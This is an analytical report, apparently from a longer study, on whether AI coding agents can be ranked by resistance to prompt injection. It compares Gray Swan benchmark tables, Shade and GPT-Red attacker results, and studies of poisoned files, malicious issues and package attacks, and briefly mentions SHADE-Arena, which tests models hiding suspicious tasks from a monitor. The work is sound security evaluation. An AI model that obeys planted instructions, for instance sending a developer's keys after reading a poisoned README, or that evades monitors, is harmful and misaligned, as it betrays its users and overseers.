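A 5 per cent risk of a false difference applies to one comparison. Ranking nine agents requires 36 comparisons. If all nine were equally vulnerable and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false difference would be 84 per cent. Comparisons that share an agent are not independent, so 84 per cent is only a guide, but the risk is still much higher than 5 per cent.

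Holm's correction keeps the overall risk at 5 per cent. For each comparison, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the agents did not differ. The tester then multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops declaring differences at the first result above 0.05. If a tester compared Codex with each of the three Claude models, scenarios would have to favour Claude by 7 to 0 in all three comparisons, whereas 6 to 0 is enough for a single comparison.

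Chandrahas applied the correction to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, were significant without the correction but not with it. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so he could not compare the models' answers question by question, which might have confirmed some of these gaps. But most security tests have far fewer independent scenarios than MMLU has questions, so they are even less able to separate neighbours in a ranking.

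The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the report. A tester who compares two agents on 20 kinds of attack and publishes only the largest gap still has to correct for all 20 comparisons. Testers can avoid much of this problem by choosing the main comparison and the number of runs before the test begins, then treating the other comparisons as ideas for a new test on new scenarios.

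## Judging whether leading agents can be ranked

The best evidence for ranking agents by security comes from a benchmark built from Gray Swan's attack competitions, because it tested models from several developers against the same attacks. Anthropic published one set of results in July 2026, in its system card for Claude Opus 5, and a second set followed in September.

### The July results

The July version had 28 scenarios covering coding, graphical interfaces and other tools. Competitors wrote the attacks, all of which aimed at irreversible harm such as leaking private data or destroying files. The benchmark kept 1,130 of these attacks that worked on many of the models the competitors had targeted. Every model ran with extended thinking.

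| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

All four Claude models did better than all five from other developers. A single attack attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5 did.

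With only 28 scenarios, small gaps between models mean little. If each scenario counts equally, one where the attack always succeeds within 15 attempts adds 3.6 percentage points to a model's score. Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol are 3.5 points apart, so a single scenario could account for their order, as it could for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The gap between Opus 5 and Muse Spark equals about four scenarios, so it is harder to dismiss.

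### The September results

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic reported results on a larger version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

| Model | One attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2 per cent within 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24 and 53 per cent. The Claude models were still ahead in September, but the closest rival's rate was less than twice as high, compared with eight times that of Opus 5 in July. Anthropic calls all its models "substantially more robust" than other frontier models, but Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash differ by only 2.7 percentage points, or one scenario in 37.

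The attack success rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0 to 4.8 per cent. If the model did as well as before on the original 28 scenarios, attackers must have succeeded about 13.5 per cent of the time on the nine new ones. The test conditions had also changed, because Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. When a classifier flags a request as risky, an older model answers instead, which for cybersecurity requests is Opus 4.8.

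Because of this fallback, some scores combine results from more than one model. Opus 4.8 and other older models answered 23 per cent of Fable 5.1's runs and 60 per cent of Fable 5's. This made little difference for Fable 5.1, as one attack succeeded in the 1,653 fallback runs and four succeeded in the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Fable 5.1's score therefore depends on five successful attacks. If the attacks were independent, the expected number of successes in a test of this size could be from about 2 to 12. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate, about 28 attacks would have succeeded in the same number of runs, so Fable 5.1 probably did better on these attacks.

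### Objections to using these results as a ranking

The benchmark tests models rather than the products developers choose between. It leaves out Codex's sandbox, Claude Code's auto mode, and the filters Anthropic built specifically against prompt injection. Bagmar and Saraf's package tests showed that the same model can catch an attack in one harness and miss it in another.

It also mixes coding with other work. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1 per cent of cases on graphical interfaces, 0.3 per cent in coding and never with other tools. Graphical interfaces therefore account for most of Fable 5.1's score, although developers working in a terminal don't use them. The mix also makes models harder to compare, because Qwen 3.8 was not tested on graphical interfaces.

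Other developers' models ran on their public endpoints, which may include safeguards that the Claude models lacked. Such safeguards would normally lower the other models' attack success rates, so they are a reason to doubt the exact figures but not Anthropic's lead.

**Who ran the test.** In July, Anthropic wrote that "we" selected the attacks and evaluated the Claude models. The September card credits Gray Swan with both, which is better, but Anthropic helped build the benchmark and decides when to publish its results. The paper on the original competition, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has authors from OpenAI and Meta as well as Anthropic, but none from Google.

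The organisers of that competition gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models, so a good score may partly reflect how well the laboratory used those attacks. The later scenarios are new, which limits this advantage but does not remove it, because competitors reuse attack methods.

Keeping only attacks that work on many models makes the test fairer, but it discards attacks that exploit a weakness specific to one model. A real attacker who knows which agent a company uses would look for such a weakness. The benchmark therefore measures resistance to attacks that work on many models, so a model with unusual flaws could score well.

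Models that the competitors attacked are also at a disadvantage, because some of the attacks were made for them. In July, Anthropic warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result was not comparable for this reason, and in September it reported only models that had not been targets. That rule is sensible, but it excludes some older models and leaves only models that have never faced attacks developed specifically against them.

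### A different attacker reverses the order

Anthropic also tests its coding models with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. According to the September card, Gray Swan trains Shade on earlier Claude models and then runs it "unchanged" on the new ones, a point the Opus 5 card left unclear. The test therefore measures how well attacks learned on older models transfer to newer ones.

Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The table compares Claude models, all with thinking on, across the tests. The probes are Anthropic's filters on incoming text.

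| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, July, 15 attempts | Gray Swan benchmark, September, 15 attempts | Shade, July | Shade, September | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – | 0.31% | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.56% | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | – | 6.5% | – | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% | – | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

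Which model ranks first for coding depends on the test. Opus 5 had the best result in the July benchmark, ahead of Sonnet 5. Against the stronger Shade, Sonnet 5 had the best result of the four models and Opus 5 had the worst. With the probes on, Fable 5.1 came first.

Opus 5's two Shade results show how much the configuration matters. Its attack success rate rose from 0.56 to 2.68 per cent with the same attacker and scenarios, possibly because Opus 4.8 answered 57 per cent of the requests sent to Opus 5 in the second test. Opus 4.8 also answered at least 95 per cent of the requests sent to the two Fable models, and Anthropic says this fallback almost entirely explains why they did worse than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. None of Sonnet 5's requests went to another model.

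The stronger attacker had no success in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. All its successes came from requests passed to Opus 4.8, and it succeeded in about 88 per cent of those. Because the classifier selected which requests to pass on, the attacks left for Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist, so these results don't show that it would have resisted the others.

Anthropic considers the stronger Shade a useful stress test but too permissive to represent real attackers, because it practised on the same scenarios it was tested on. The two cards give Shade results only for Claude models, so they cannot show whether a comparable attacker would also change how different developers' models rank against each other.

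Gray Swan also found that, in its earlier tests, runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had in fact used thinking. In the computer-use test, correcting this raised Opus 5's rate without thinking from 0.39 per cent in the July card to 3.57 per cent. Its rate with thinking fell from 0.54 to 0.18 per cent, so the fallback is unlikely to explain the rise. The July figures for these models without thinking are unusable.

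### What developers disclose

OpenAI added prompt injection results to the GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained. Direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time. Indirect attacks, which matter more for coding agents, succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. TechRepublic notes that these rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in real use.

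The same three models appear in the Gray Swan benchmark in the opposite order:

| Model | OpenAI's indirect test | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |

The differences in OpenAI's test are small and may be partly due to chance, but they give no sign that Luna is more than twice as vulnerable as Sol. Although Sol's rate of 3.77 per cent is close to its 3.1 per cent for a single attempt in the Gray Swan benchmark, the two tests rank the three models differently, so they do not measure the same thing.

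OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that the share of indirect attacks its models resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. The first figure matches Sol's failure rate of 3.77 per cent, while Astra's failure rate is 0.21 per cent, about 18 times lower. Both figures come from OpenAI's own test, so comparing them with each other is much more useful than comparing either with one of Anthropic's figures.

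The prompt injection test's main weakness is that OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra to resist prompt injection. Some of Astra's improvement may be specific to GPT-Red's style of attack. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, but it does not describe a similar precaution for the prompt injection test. OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra. Two rival developers now use this outside tester, but their results can be compared only if the attacks, number of attempts and safeguards match.

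VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 series and Meta's Llama models. By the spring, Google and Meta had disclosed less than Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Developer | Prompt injection tests disclosed by May 2026 | Success over repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | Yes |
| OpenAI | One test of connected services, using known attacks | No |
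| Google | None | No |
| Meta | AgentDojo, with 97 tasks | No |

OpenAI has since replaced its test of connected services with the GPT-Red tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on the old test. A developer that publishes no results cannot be ranked, but the lack of results is not evidence that its models are weak. Readers who treated missing figures as bad ones would misjudge Google, whose Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result of any non-Claude model in the September benchmark. Judging only by published attack rates would penalise Anthropic for running harder tests and reporting the results.

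Developers' figures can therefore be compared within one test if the conditions stay the same, as with OpenAI's results for Sol and Astra, but not across different developers' tests.

### Do the studies agree?

Several studies tested more than one product. The table lists the products from least to most often compromised. If a product ran several models, its rate is the average across them. Bagmar and Saraf's percentages are the share of attacks that the agents missed.

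| Study | Attack | Order | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Planted instructions | Claude Code 0%, Codex 6% | Anthropic commissioned the study |
| IssueTrojanBench | Malicious issues | Claude Code 41%, Cursor 67%, Codex 79% | The products ran different models |
| CIPR | Poisoned project files | Claude Code 7%, OpenCode 8%, Codex 23% | Claude Code completed no tasks |
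| AutoRedClaw | Planted instructions | Claude Code 17%, Codex 23% | The products differ by two cases in 30 |
| NameTrap | Misleading names in code | Codex 24%, Claude Code 25%, Aider 56% | Every product ran a Qwen model |
| Bagmar and Saraf | Package name with a changed hyphen or dot | Codex 2%, Copilot 8%, Claude Code 20%, Cursor 93% | Nobody had registered the names |
| Bagmar and Saraf | Dependency confusion | Claude Code and Copilot 0%, Cursor 80%, Codex 90% | Ten runs for each model |

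Claude Code did better than Codex in the first four studies. Each result has a serious weakness, but the weaknesses differ, so no single flaw explains all four. If the two products were equally secure and the studies independent, the same product would do better in all four about one time in eight. The results therefore suggest that Claude Code is more secure, and the large gaps in IssueTrojanBench and the Trajectory Labs study strengthen the evidence somewhat.

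Results for the other kinds of attack don't agree. When NameTrap gave both products the same model, they performed almost equally. For package attacks, the ranking depends on the type of attack. Codex was the best at noticing a changed hyphen but the worst at noticing dependency confusion, while Claude Code missed a fifth of the changed names but none of the dependency confusion attacks. An average across the two types would depend mostly on how many tests of each the researchers happened to include.

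Other studies compare models.

| Study | Order, least to most often compromised |
|---|---|
| Original Gray Swan competition | Claude Opus 4.5 first of 13, Gemini 2.5 Pro last |
| Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | Claude models 2–6%, Muse Spark 17%, OpenAI models 20–44% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | Claude models 1–7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 9%, most others 24–53% |
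| INFUSE | Claude Haiku 4.5 8%, GPT-5.4 13%, GPT-5 26%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 42% |
| CodeIPI | GPT-4.1 3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 11%, GPT-4o 14%, Claude Sonnet 4 31% |

A Claude model ranks first in every row except the last, where the samples are small and most of the models are old. But the first four rows all come from Gray Swan's competitions and attack collections, so they are weaker evidence than four independent studies would be. The Decoder, which reported the second row's result, also noted that attacks on the other models in that benchmark succeeded up to 92 per cent of the time. Claude has led Gray Swan's tests for about a year, though its margin has varied a great deal.

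INFUSE provides some independent support, because its researchers wrote their own attacks and used a simple coding harness. It also shows the limits of ranking by developer, since GPT-5.4 did twice as well as GPT-5, a larger gap than that between GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results support two broad tiers but not a full ranking, because neighbouring models are often separated by a single scenario and the order of the Claude models reverses when the attacker changes. The tiers reflect only how often a model follows widely shared planted instructions. Recent Claude models belong in the upper, more resistant tier, and most other models in the September benchmark belong in the lower one. Gemini 3.7 Flash is close to the boundary. GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after that benchmark's results, could also belong in the upper tier if its improvement in OpenAI's test carries over to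 other attackers.

The evidence doesn't support ranking coding agents as complete products, or even sorting them into tiers. Claude Code probably resists planted instructions better than Codex did with GPT-5.6 and earlier models, but a company worried mainly about malicious packages could reasonably reach a different conclusion. None of the studies compares Copilot, Cursor and OpenCode with both Claude Code and Codex under the same conditions and with the same models.

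### Scores for other kinds of security

Some published leaderboards that seem relevant measure a different kind of security. For example, the Agent Security League, run by the security company Endor Labs, scores the security of the code that agents write. An agent at the top of that table is a good choice for a team worried about flaws in its own software, but the ranking doesn't measure whether the agent would obey a stranger's instruction in a bug report.

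An agent can have one of these two abilities without the other. It might write excellent code for checking passwords but obey a poisoned README and send the developer's keys to an attacker. Another agent might ignore every planted instruction but routinely write code that is open to SQL injection. Attacks such as NameTrap's involve both abilities, because an outsider causes the agent to write insecure code, and a test must include an attacker to detect them.

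Misuse scores cause similar confusion. In Anthropic's September card, Opus 5 refused 83.6 per cent of malicious requests in Claude Code and Sonnet 5 refused 90.7 per cent, but in those tests the user is the attacker. A VentureBeat article about measuring prompt injection cites Promptfoo's finding that the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3 to 78.5 per cent over several turns, but those attacks were jailbreaks. The article also reports results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious task without a monitor noticing. Despite its name, SHADE-Arena does not use the Shade attacker.

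### What a defensible ranking would need

Existing tests already contain most of the parts of a good ranking, but no single test combines them.

| Requirement | Best existing example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The same threat model for every agent | Gray Swan benchmark | Complete coding products |
| Named configurations | Trajectory Labs gives versions and permission modes | More than two products |
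| Attacks that developers have not seen | Trajectory Labs withheld its scenarios from Anthropic | Results for each scenario |
| Attackers who adapt to each agent | Gray Swan's public competitions | Equal effort against every agent |
| Malicious packages | Bagmar and Saraf | Registered names and realistic malware |
| Usefulness, with and without attacks | INFUSE and CodeIPI | Commercial products |
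| An independent operator | The academic studies, such as INFUSE | Stable funding and repeated tests |
| Regular renewal | Gray Swan's new rounds | An unchanged reference agent in each round |

Evaluators should test each agent in the mode its maker recommends for ordinary work, and again with its safeguards off. Users need the first result, and the second shows how much of the agent's resistance to attack comes from the model itself. If a product hands some requests to another model, evaluators should report how often that happened and the attack success rate for each model, as Anthropic now does.

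The organiser should choose the scenarios and publish the results for every agent on the same day. At present, a developer usually reports results for its new model at release, when attackers have had the least time to study it, and compares it with rivals that may have been public for months. Developers could still help by providing access and checking the set-up for faults, as long as they cannot see the hidden attacks or withdraw after a poor result.

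The test would also have to be larger than most existing ones. As estimated in the previous section, distinguishing a success rate of 2 per cent from one of 6 per cent takes about 205 scenarios with 10 runs each. For eight agents, that is 16,400 runs for one kind of attack, before any correction for the 28 comparisons between them. Testing both planted instructions and packages would double the number of runs. This scale is achievable, since INFUSE ran 41,824 attacks in a simple harness. However, commercial products would cost more to test, and writing 205 good scenarios would take longer than running them. Agents should share a place in the ranking if the test can't separate their results.

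Even then, which agent is safest overall would depend on the attacks the user expects. Suppose planted instructions succeed against one agent 1 per cent of the time and malicious packages 10 per cent of the time, while each kind of attack succeeds against a second agent 4 per cent of the time. The first agent is safer only if planted instructions make up more than two-thirds of the attacks it meets. A separate table for each kind of attack would let teams choose an agent that suits their work, whether they handle public bug reports or install many new packages.
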